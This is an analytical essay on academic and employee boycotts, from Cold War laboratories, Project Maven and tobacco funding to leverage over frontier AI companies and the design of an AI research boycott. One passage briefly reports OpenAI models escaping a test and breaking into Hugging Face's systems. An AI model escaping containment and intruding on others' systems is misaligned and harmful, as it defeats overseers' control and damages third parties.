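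Stanford's trustees voted in May 1969 to separate SRI from the university without restrictions, because they thought restrictions would cripple a first-rate research institute. SRI was to pay Stanford 1% of its operating revenue, up to a total of $25 million, so the university would still receive income from SRI's research after the separation.

Stanford's faculty also banned classified research on campus, where the electronics laboratories held about $2 million in contracts that broke the new rules. One of these laboratories had closed by the autumn. Twenty-five of its staff moved to SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts with them, and another six went into business for themselves. The protesters then had to take their protests to SRI, which the university no longer controlled. A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive* lists flyers for a January 1971 demonstration against an electronic warfare briefing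 there.

The rejected covenants would have addressed displacement directly by binding the institute after the sale. Some committee members called them "hazy", and somebody would have had to enforce them. But a demand that a university close or sell a laboratory places no limits on the buyer, and both universities could satisfy their critics on campus by changing who owned the work.

### Google and Project Maven

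The protest against Project Maven came from Google's own employees, so it was closer to a strike than to a boycott. The Pentagon had started Maven in 2017 to detect and track objects and people in footage from surveillance aircraft. After Google's role became public in March 2018, several employees resigned and thousands signed a petition (The Intercept, 2019). Within months, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

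This was a bigger concession than those in the disputes over KAIST or NeurIPS, because Google gave up a project that it plainly wanted. Its executives had played the contract down as worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that they expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

The Pentagon had many other candidates. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017, according to Fortune (2018). The Pentagon also did not need a new main contractor, because Google had worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia company that stayed on the project. Tech Inquiry's *DNL DataFusion*, citing an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, reports that Maven issued four contracts and one cooperative agreement between September 2018 and February 2020. Three of the contracts went to ECS Federal, and the agreement went to Carnegie Mellon University.

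According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft started similar work on aerial footage in 2019 for about $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 for about $20 million. Both were subcontractors to ECS Federal. Their subcontracts do not name Maven, although others under the same deal do, according to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit*. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had a $91.2 million Maven contract from September 2020 to November 2022. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who studies procurement records, doubts that Palantir "took over" from Google, because outsiders don't know what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing (Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*). Several companies probably took on the work.

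Google's exit may have delayed the programme somewhat. Another supplier, Rebellion Defense, reportedly failed at its share of the work. But later events show no clear sign of a delay. Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Palantir's Maven software become a programme of record, which gives it its own line in the defence budget (DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026)). The software analyses battlefield data and identifies targets, and by then it was the American military's main AI system, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026).

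Google also returned to military AI work. Its 2018 principles ruled out building AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. By May it was one of eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks (EconoTimes (2026), in *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the April announcement, and resigned in October (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google's employees had won a real decision in 2018, but the company could reverse it once its managers and the market had changed.

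### The tobacco money that universities refused

In September 2017, the cigarette company Philip Morris International set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World to fund research on ending smoking, and promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The World Health Organization refused to work with it, and in January 2018 the deans of leading North American public health schools announced that they were "not accepting funding from or pursuing work with this Foundation" (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2018)). *North American public health schools decline funding from tobacco funded foundation* (Dyer (2018)) reported that 19 deans had signed by early February. The deans also said they would seek answers about the foundation as details emerged. The Wire Science took this to mean that they might reconsider if the foundation proved independent, which would make their refusal a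 conditional boycott, though with a rather vague condition for ending it.

In 2018, its first full year, the foundation received $80 million and spent $6.46 million on research grants, less than the $7.59 million it spent on communications. It left $47.45 million unspent. Legg, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, concluded from its tax return that it was struggling to recruit independent researchers. An anti-tobacco project of Bloomberg Philanthropies funded their work, and a new foundation might be slow to spend for other reasons, but researchers rarely leave so much grant money unclaimed.

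The foundation's grant-making recovered. In *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World after two years*, Etter (2020) reported that it had approved $156 million in grants since its launch. At the end of 2018, the total was about $26 million, including grants already paid and those approved for later payment. If the two totals cover the same kinds of grant, approvals grew about sixfold in little more than a year, so the refusals slowed the foundation's funding but did not stop it.

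The boycotts had more effect on who took the foundation's money. Only about one in six of its grantees in 2019 seemed to be based at academic institutions, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, and several researchers it funded had taken tobacco money before. BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, returned its grant, and the University of Cape Town declined further funding under pressure from its health sciences staff. A journal withdrew a special issue that the foundation had planned, after the journal's managing editors learned of the link to the tobacco industry.

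Philip Morris cut its payments to $45 million in 2020 and $17.5 million in 2022. In autumn 2023 it ended the agreement with a last grant of $122.5 million. By then the foundation had received about $407 million of the $960 million originally promised. The foundation's new chief executive, Clifford Douglas, a veteran anti-smoking campaigner, said he wanted to re-establish it as a credible organisation and find funders outside the industry (Asian Trader). Public health bodies had denied it credibility, so his statement is fairly direct evidence that their refusal contributed to the break. The company may also have stopped paying because the foundation brought it so little goodwill.

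Health bodies rejected the foundation because of its funding structure, not the particular policies it favoured, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article on the international tobacco-control treaty. The foundation, now called Global Action to End Smoking, has since cut its tie to Philip Morris, which might have satisfied them, but it still lives mostly on investments it bought with the company's money. It had $115.4 million in assets at the end of 2025, and its tax return for that year listed one new contribution, of $5,585 (Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*). Its bylaws would let it take tobacco money again. After the name change, the World Health Organization repeated that it would not partner with the foundation.

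The foundation lacked respectability, which consultants and researchers with industry ties could not supply, so the deans were much harder to replace than you would expect from their share of the world's research. Philip Morris could still pay for studies of its products directly, as it had before, but those studies would carry its name.

### Two halts in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The first kind would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The second would put DNA from cancer-causing or other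 animal viruses into bacteria.

The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the technique. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments, which involved a virus that causes tumours in rodents. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for a great deal of American biology, set up the advisory committee that the letter requested. Berg later recalled that everyone observed the pause. It lasted about seven months, until participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safety measures for riskier experiments. In 1976 NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants.

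Compliance became less consistent once there was money to be made. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several teams raced to produce insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it, then had to destroy the results and start again. American rules required a high-security laboratory for experiments on the human insulin gene, so in 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its work to one at Porton Down in England.

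The halt on mirror life is more recent. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in *Science* and argued that nobody should create such an organism unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts.

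One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project. The group did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror molecules, some of which could become drugs that the body breaks down slowly. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed at what point between a molecule and a cell the work should stop. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins, because it would help drug makers but also be a large step towards a living cell.

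The halt on mirror life has had an easier test than the 1974 pause. The scientists who called for it thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had to give up an experiment that was ready to run.

### What made the difference

In both biological cases, few teams could do the work, the main funders were sympathetic, there was no large commercial reward yet, and the researchers accepted that the work was dangerous. Because there are only two cases and all four conditions held in both, nobody can say exactly how much each condition contributed, though the failures give some clues.

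The Draper case shows that a shortage of capable teams helps a boycott only if the people on those teams want to stop. Hardly anyone else could have built a Trident missile's guidance system, but that gave power to Draper's engineers, not to the students outside. Maven met none of the conditions, because a hundred companies were interested and the customer was determined to buy. Replacements were also available, on a smaller scale, when OpenAI left the Caltech Mathathon and other sponsors remained, and when missile defence managers had ten proposals for every grant they could afford. In the tobacco case the objection was to the funder, but rival funders also kept away, and the schools that refused the money had other income.

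Commercial reward affected how long restraint lasted. Recombinant DNA researchers waited seven months when the reward was a scientific paper, but some cut corners within three years, when the reward came from producing insulin.

The table applies the conditions to frontier AI and to a narrower technique that only a few university groups have mastered.

| Condition | Frontier AI | A technique known to a few university groups |
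|---|---|---|
| Few capable teams | Partly met: few companies, but in rival countries | Met until the groups publish or their students leave |
| Funders who agree | Not met: investors and governments want faster progress | Possible, if a few public agencies pay for most of it |
| No large commercial reward | Not met | Often met at first |
| Researchers accept the danger | Divided | Possible, if the danger is specific |

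Frontier AI therefore looks more like Maven than like mirror life. The last condition is the one it is most likely to meet, since many of the people who build these systems say they are afraid of them. But Draper's engineers could take their contracts with them because they agreed with one another. An AI company whose researchers are divided can continue with the willing ones, and if it stops, its competitors have good reason to hire them.

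A boycott is more likely to work against a narrow technique. Suppose three university groups know how to make a swarm of small drones choose targets without a radio link to an operator. If all three refuse to develop it further, and their funding agencies decline to fund a fourth group, d could stay low for some years. The danger is also concrete enough for the researchers to agree on, as Berg's colleagues could agree about toxin genes.

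Even then, AI researchers would have a harder task than biologists. Repeating a forbidden experiment in 1974 required a laboratory, living materials and practical skill, whereas much of what a rival needs to copy an AI technique may be in a published paper and its code, which cost almost nothing to download. A halt is most likely to work before publication, when a few people can still keep a technique from others by refusing to take part. After that, an arms company may only need to hire one of their former students to reproduce it.

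### What a delay is worth

When research moves elsewhere, the boycott may still make it slower or more expensive. The benefit depends on the kind of harm. If a targeting system would kill innocent people every year it was in use, delaying it by a year would spare a year's victims, even if the system itself were unchanged. Delaying a technology that might cause a single catastrophe only postpones the risk, unless people use the time to make the technology safer.

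Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if a careful company builds it now, and each further year of safety research would cut that by one percentage point. A boycott that delayed the system by a year would reduce the risk to 9%. But if the project also moved to a careless company, and that added two points, the risk would be 11%. The boycott would then have to delay the work by more than two years to reduce the risk. These figures are invented, but anyone assessing a boycott has to weigh the delay against the risk of such a move, because the institutions most sensitive to criticism are often the ones that would have taken more care. MIT, for example, had a committee that reviewed its laboratory's proposals until the university gave the laboratory up.

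Extra cost reduces research only when the budget is fixed. If a laboratory has to pay 10% more for everything because academics won't help, the same money buys about 9% less work. That could matter to a university group funded by one grant, but it matters much less to a customer that can raise the budget, as the Pentagon did when it nearly tripled the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract in a year. Costs also don't always rise, as Draper's separation from MIT showed.

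## What leverage do researchers have over companies building frontier AI?

Unlike MIT, which had a missile laboratory it could give up, universities have little frontier AI work to give up, because companies already do nearly all of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them on their own and another five jointly with universities, while a university working alone built one. Researchers choose the list by hand, so it isn't a complete count, but the gap is too wide for their choices to explain.

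Computing power accounts for much of the gap. The research group Epoch AI estimates that private owners' share of the world's AI computing capacity grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. UT News (2025) reported that the University of Texas at Austin, which claims the lead in academic computing, had just passed 5,000 AI chips. If each were as powerful as an H100, OpenAI would have had about 350 times as much computing power. The gap is growing. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) puts the annual growth of university computing at 18% and that of industrial computing at 78%. At those rates, university capacity would be 2.3 times as large after five years, and industrial capacity almost 18 times as large.

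Universities still train the researchers, but most then leave academia. The Computing Research Association surveys North American departments about their graduates. Among those who earned American computing PhDs in 2025 and whose jobs the departments knew, 61.7% went into industry and 32.2% stayed in academia. The split varies from year to year. At departments that answered every survey, industry's share had dropped to 54.8% in 2024. For AI specialists in the United States and Canada, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts industry's share, which had stopped growing, at 62.75% in 2024.

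### What companies need from academics

Companies depend on universities most for recruits, but professors can't withhold them, because graduates decide where to work. A professor can refuse to host recruiters or recommend students, but that mostly harms the students. Companies also have more candidates than they used to, since the number of computer science doctorates at the departments CRA follows over time rose by half between 2020 and 2025. The supply may tighten, because new enrolments fell by 15% in 2025, and Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. For now, a company that loses a promising graduate can usually hire another, unless the one it lost is among the few people who know a particular technique.

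Peer review is much easier for a company to do without. Academics referee the papers that company researchers send to conferences, but companies keep much of their most valuable work to themselves and don't need referees for it. In 2025 the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models did not release their training code. If academics refused to review company papers, this would mainly hurt the people who wrote them, because publications help them find their next job.

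Outside evaluation is harder to replace because a company cannot evaluate itself independently. It can pay a consultancy to test a model, but the public has more reason to believe evaluators who gain nothing from a good result. But refusing to evaluate is an odd way to restrain dangerous research, since it removes a check on work that will probably go ahead anyway. Evaluators have a better case for refusing particular terms, such as a ban on publishing their findings.

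Academics also supply knowledge that companies use to train and test their models. They can't take back what they have published, but they can decline to write new problems or grade a model's answers, and this help may be growing more valuable. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that AI-generated text can fully replace human writing in the early stages of training. It also described a small model that matched one nearly 90 times its size on several tests because its developers had chosen their data carefully. A refusal would hurt companies more in fields where few people can do the work. Thousands of people can check an undergraduate physics problem, but perhaps a few dozen can judge a new argument in a narrow branch of number theory.

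Respectability may be the most valuable thing academics give AI companies. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told the magazine Coda Story that the companies present their mathematical results as proof that they can solve everything. That claim is more convincing when respected mathematicians confirm the results. Timothy Gowers, whose blog post had prompted the boycott of Elsevier, helped to verify one of OpenAI's proofs. Max Weinreich, a mathematician at the City University of New York, wants his colleagues to stop using AI and to "use our intellectual authority to oppose its development". If mathematicians withheld their approval as a group, the companies would have no substitute for it. But a company needs only a few eminent people to vouch for it, so a refusal by most of the profession could fail if three or four Fields medallists continued to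 do so.

### What academics need from companies

In return, academics get money, computing power and access to models. In 2026 UCLA's engineering school opened a $125 million semiconductor centre with Meta and four chip-industry companies, according to *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility* (2026), an opinion column in the student newspaper Daily Bruin. Governments and foundations could replace some of this money, but rarely right away. A professor whose students are supported by a company grant has to find them other funding before she can refuse the grant.

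Computing power is the hardest of the three to find elsewhere. *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026) describes a typical job candidate who listens politely to a university's offer and then asks about its computers. At most institutions the answer is discouraging. An academic who gives up a company's computing credits may have to abandon her line of research, so the cost of refusing (k in the earlier model) can be far higher than that of cancelling a visit to KAIST.

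Access to models is easier to replace, but only for some research. Of the notable models released in 2025, 45 were available only through an online connection that their developers control. Models that anyone can download and modify were the second most common kind, and an academic studying how language models reason can often use one of those. But studying the dangers of a particular company's strongest system requires access that only the company can grant.

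Some academics want their universities to depend less on AI companies. In *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (June 2025), Guest, van Rooij and colleagues called on Dutch universities to reconsider any direct financial relationship with these companies, and compared the industry to tobacco and oil. They did not say they would withhold anything if the universities kept the money. A university that did reduce its dependence would make it easier for its staff to join a later boycott, even if that was not its aim.

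### What employees can withhold

The companies' own researchers have much more leverage than outsiders because they do the contested work. Pay gives some idea of how hard the best of them are to replace. Competition to hire them in 2025 pushed a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Axios report *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). High pay also means researchers stand to lose more money by refusing, especially if they would forfeit shares by leaving. Employees put their names to two large petitions this year, but did not threaten in them to withhold their work.

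The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the letter initially had more than 450 signers, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half kept their names off the public list. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand.

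The signatories wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". A threshold pledge is meant to overcome this lack of assurance. But the signatories did not promise to stop work if their leaders gave in, so executives could learn how many employees objected but not how many would leave.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the company would draw the same lines as Anthropic. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal. Google announced its own classified contract in April. The employees had won less than Google's staff did over Project Maven in 2018, although this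 time they also faced a government prepared to punish refusal, which had cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a national security risk.

The second petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. Its signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that the results could exceed anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison later reported a total of 1,324.

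The table shows where most of the first 1,134 worked, based on akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The shares of staff come from an estimate quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The estimate divides slightly later counts by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
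| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |

The Google share is probably too high, because it divides the number of signatories from all of Google by the staff of Google DeepMind alone. But the LinkedIn staff counts include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers, and thezvi points out that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed.

This petition put no pressure on the companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down. They also did not pledge to stop work themselves. Anthropic's chief executive signed the petition, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signing therefore carried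 little risk, which may be why only 24% of the signatories stayed anonymous, about half the proportion in February.

Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, complained that the petition's wording played down the danger. Thezvi agreed in part, but thought that stronger language would have lost too many important signatories. Both may be right. The petition is good evidence that many people at the top of the industry are worried, but it reveals almost nothing about what they would give up.

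### Researchers' influence at OpenAI

Employees seem to have had more effect by arguing inside the companies. Curi reported on 2 October that a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI had challenged executives and changed the company's politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that campaigns for the AI industry after some researchers criticised the group openly. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill to make AI companies more transparent and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees said they had helped bring about this change.

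A company spokesperson gave a different explanation, welcoming the internal debate but telling Curi that OpenAI's positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and on how fast it was advancing. In July the company had seen its models escape from a test and break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. People close to the industry added that executives now thought some regulation was inevitable and wanted to influence its terms.

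The cancelled donation fits the employees' account best, because researchers had criticised that group specifically. The support for legislation looks like a change, since in September the New York legislator Alex Bores was still pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. But its cause is harder to identify, because the break-in, the political backlash and the researchers all put pressure on the company to support legislation within a few months.

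These were decisions about lobbying, and none of them required OpenAI to drop a research project. Altman did pause model training in the summer, but he attributed that to the Hugging Face incident. That frightening accident may have changed what OpenAI's researchers worked on more in a few days than either petition did.

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information and breaking the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. Curi interpreted this as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. Outsiders can't tell whether the three were dissidents, careless or both. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make speaking out seem riskier to a researcher considering it, particularly if her evidence comes from internal documents.

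### Rivals in other companies and in China

If all of one company's researchers refused to work, other companies would still be building frontier AI. By Epoch AI's median estimates, five leading developers together had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic had 1.19 million of these, so if it had stopped, the other four would have kept 81% of the total. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which could in time rent any idle chips to a competitor.

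A walkout at the leading company could still slow frontier AI development until a competitor caught up. That might take years if the leader were far ahead, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close enough that it would probably take months. This is why "Pacing the Frontier" was addressed to a government. Its signatories thought competition prevented any company from slowing down alone.

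American officials make the same argument about countries. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. China produced 30 notable models in 2025 and the United States produced 50, so Chinese companies could continue without American ones. Bessent's claim that they would is a prediction, and his government had its own reasons to resist regulation. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and signed the petition, thought an agreement between the two countries would be enough to begin with. Refusal by American researchers can't directly produce such an agreement, and hardly any of the petition's signatories are in a position to pressure a Chinese laboratory.

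### When AI does the research

Employees' leverage also depends on how much of their work AI can do. Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its own systems, according to Axios. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", Axios reported. SiliconANGLE gives two examples from earlier in the year. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 helped optimise the chips it ran on, and one of its changes sped up its text generation by more than 20%. Anthropic used Claude to build an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) that studied a technique for supervising future models.

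Writing code is just one part of research, so a walkout might still do Anthropic more than a fifth of the harm it would have done before. People still have to decide what is worth trying and notice when an agent has made a mistake. If ten agents depend on one researcher's judgement, her departure may stop ten lines of work instead of the one it would have stopped in the past.

Automation therefore affects some employees' leverage more than others'. Engineers who mostly write routine code have probably lost much of theirs already, because a model can do that work if they leave. Researchers who choose the experiments may have gained some. Suppose a project needs ten people, and agents learn to do the work of six. The company can then finish it with the four employees most willing to work on it, as long as at least one of them can direct it. If agents learn to direct projects too, human researchers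 will have little left to withhold in a boycott.

Nobody knows how long this will take, but AI has already begun to speed up its own development, as Axios reported in September. Anyone planning a refusal that depends on employees' skills therefore has a reason to act soon, but the people with the most leverage today may be reluctant to use it before they see a clear danger.

### Should worried researchers stay or refuse?

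The people most likely to refuse are those who worry most about the risks, and many of them work on safety. Suppose a company has 80 researchers making its models more capable and 20 making them safer. If four of the 80 and ten of the 20 walk out, the company loses 5% of its work on capabilities and half its work on safety. The walkout would slow the company slightly and probably make its products more dangerous. These numbers are invented, but most collective refusals would lean toward safety researchers to some extent, because people choose for themselves whether to join.

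Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and is on the July list of signatories to "Pacing the Frontier", announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, he argued that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed itself to be the only responsible laboratory. If he is right, the belief that careful people do more good by taking part in the race helps keep it going.

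His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. The two men disagreed mainly about what someone with these beliefs should do.

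Jacob Tsimerman, by contrast, announced in late July that he was joining OpenAI, a few hours after he received the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. He had written at length about his fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and he said he would work on the company's safety team, according to Coda Story. One professor, speaking off the record, called it "a dick move". Neither Tsimerman nor OpenAI answered the magazine's questions, so his full reasons aren't known.

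Researchers can easily make a case for joining or staying at these companies. The companies have the strongest models and the computers to study them, while Stanford HAI found a few years ago that academics with any access to AI chips typically had between one and eight. If a researcher turns down the job, someone else will take it, perhaps someone who cares less about the danger. Insiders can also argue with executives, and the changes at OpenAI suggest that executives sometimes listen.

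Those who favour refusing reply that the company benefits from employing a worried scientist whatever she achieves there. OpenAI can point to a Fields medallist on its safety team when critics call it reckless. Resigning shows the public how seriously a researcher takes the danger in a way that signing a petition can't, because she gives up her salary. Coxon's announcement prompted other researchers to disclose that they too thought AI could cause human extinction, according to the Daily Bruin column. But a researcher can resign from a company only once, and after the news coverage ends she has less access and influence than she had before she left.

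If a company can replace a researcher with someone 90% as good, it loses only a tenth of her contribution when she leaves, whether she makes its models more capable or safer. If the best replacement is only 30% as good, it loses 70%, or seven times as much. Being hard to replace therefore strengthens the case for refusing if she makes models more capable, and the case for staying if she does safety work that the company uses.

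Coxon's objection still applies to safety researchers if their work lets the company move faster. A better safeguard makes a model less dangerous, but it may also lead managers to release it sooner. So a safety researcher needs to estimate what the company would do without her. Her work is a clear gain if the company would release the model anyway, but if it would otherwise wait, she may be making the model safer while shortening the delay.

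Anthropic's recent conduct is mixed evidence on whether companies will delay their work for safety. In February it dropped its promise to pause, but in November it delayed a model for six weeks. A company may well be willing to wait a few weeks for its safety team, but not a year.

The proposed threshold pledge for laboratory staff would have allowed a middle course, in which they stop advancing the models and agree to work only on safety. This avoids the loss of safety staff, but it depends on being able to distinguish safety work from work that advances the models.

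Staying and leaving also depend on each other more than the argument suggests. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives had to take safety seriously and accept regulation if they wanted to keep their best researchers. That is true only if the researchers might leave. Those who stay and argue therefore benefit when a colleague occasionally resigns. If a company became sure that nobody else would follow Coxon, it would have less reason to listen to Hubinger.

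### Where a refusal would be felt most

Academics have the most leverage over institutions that can't operate without them. A university centre like UCLA's needs professors to run its projects and students to do the work, and a dean can't quickly replace tenured staff who refuse to take part. The dean can also usually make the decision the boycotters want. William Chang, who founded a machine-learning group at UCLA, told the Daily Bruin that if OpenAI didn't build the next chatbot, "somebody else will". His point is fair for OpenAI but applies less to a university centre whose value lies in its own professors' expertise.

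Conferences depend even more on voluntary work, as became clear when Chinese researchers objected to NeurIPS's rules. In March 2026 two mathematicians, Ila Varma and Tarik Aougab, called for a boycott of their field's largest congress, in Philadelphia, over the war in Iran and the treatment of foreign visitors to the United States. More than 2,600 people signed the call. The turnout in July disappointed organisers and funders, according to several sources cited by Coda Story. The boycott may have reduced attendance, but so did American visa rules. Varma said that most African mathematicians who tried to attend could not enter the country. AI companies were invited to the congress, and a similar campaign could target such invitations, since a congress can do without a company's stand more easily than without speakers.

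Sponsored programmes are vulnerable for a similar reason. A company pays for a contest, a fellowship or a chair partly to win academics' goodwill, and if they object, the sponsorship creates ill will instead. OpenAI took a day to withdraw from the Caltech Mathathon. But a sponsor gives up little by leaving, so success against a programme doesn't give boycotters reason to expect success against the company's main research.

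Only scarce specialists can withhold something that companies building frontier AI need. Some are academics who could refuse to join or consult for a company, which would matter most in a new field where the company can't yet train its own people. Most already work in the industry. The first five names on the July list belong to the research chiefs of Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who could delay a training run more effectively than thousands of outside academics could by refusing to review papers. One of them, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He and his counterparts could act on that without organising a boycott, but they would have to persuade their chief executives and investors to accept falling behind.

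## How should a boycott of risky AI research be designed?

A university research centre can't run without professors, which gives the organisers of a boycott leverage, but they can waste it. In this hypothetical case, an American public university and an AI company plan a centre where AI agents will design and run experiments on how to train better AI models. The company will pay $50 million over five years and supply the computing power. The university will supply a building, 12 of its 40 professors with the right expertise, and about 60 doctoral students and postdocs. The draft contract doesn't provide for outside safety evaluation, so no independent evaluator would test what the agents can do or whether the staff can stop them. The university's president intends to sign in six months. A dozen worried researchers, some of them at the university, are considering a boycott.

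### Ask privately first

The researchers should start by writing privately to the president, saying what they want and giving her six weeks to reply. The NeurIPS dispute turned out to be over a rule that the law didn't require, and a private letter can uncover a mistake like that without a public fight. The researchers should also say in the letter that they are prepared to refuse to work with the centre, since threats of sanctions have succeeded more often than sanctions themselves.

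They should also ask to see the draft contract. If the university refuses, they may be able to get it under public-records law. *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026) reports that faculty at the University of Colorado Boulder obtained technology contracts this way, and that a petition then pushed administrators to delay introducing OpenAI's software on campus.

Asking privately takes six weeks, nearly a quarter of the time left before the signing. The president could use those weeks to prepare her publicity or to sign early.

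### Make one demand that the president can meet

The researchers could demand that the university sign only if the contract gives a named outside evaluator access to every system the centre trains or runs, and the right to publish its findings. The university would also have to publish those clauses. The evaluator could then confirm that it had access, whereas the KAIST boycotters had only the president's word. The university's president could agree to these terms without waiting for a government, whereas the Hungarian universities needed a new law.

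The demand should describe the work and not just name the centre, or the university could move the same project to another department. It should also cover only the university's own conduct, because one university can accept an evaluator whatever others do. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to each laboratory's doubt that the others would follow.

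The drawback is that the centre will probably open, and some people who think nobody should automate AI research will refuse to sign a demand that allows it. But if the boycotters demanded closure and won, the company could do the work in its own laboratories with no outside evaluator, much as Draper's engineers continued their work without oversight from MIT's review committee.

### Decide what to withhold and whom to spare

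The KAIST boycott also affected departments that were not involved. Signatories could spare such departments by refusing only to take a post at the targeted centre, join its projects, advise it or speak at its events. But the deans of those departments would then have no reason to complain to the university's president.

To put more pressure on a university's president, signatories could also refuse to sit on the university's advisory boards or give its prestigious public lectures. Managers value these services more than students do, so the burden would be harder to shift onto people with less power. A president can tolerate cancelled lectures for a long time, though, so most of the pressure would still come from bad publicity.

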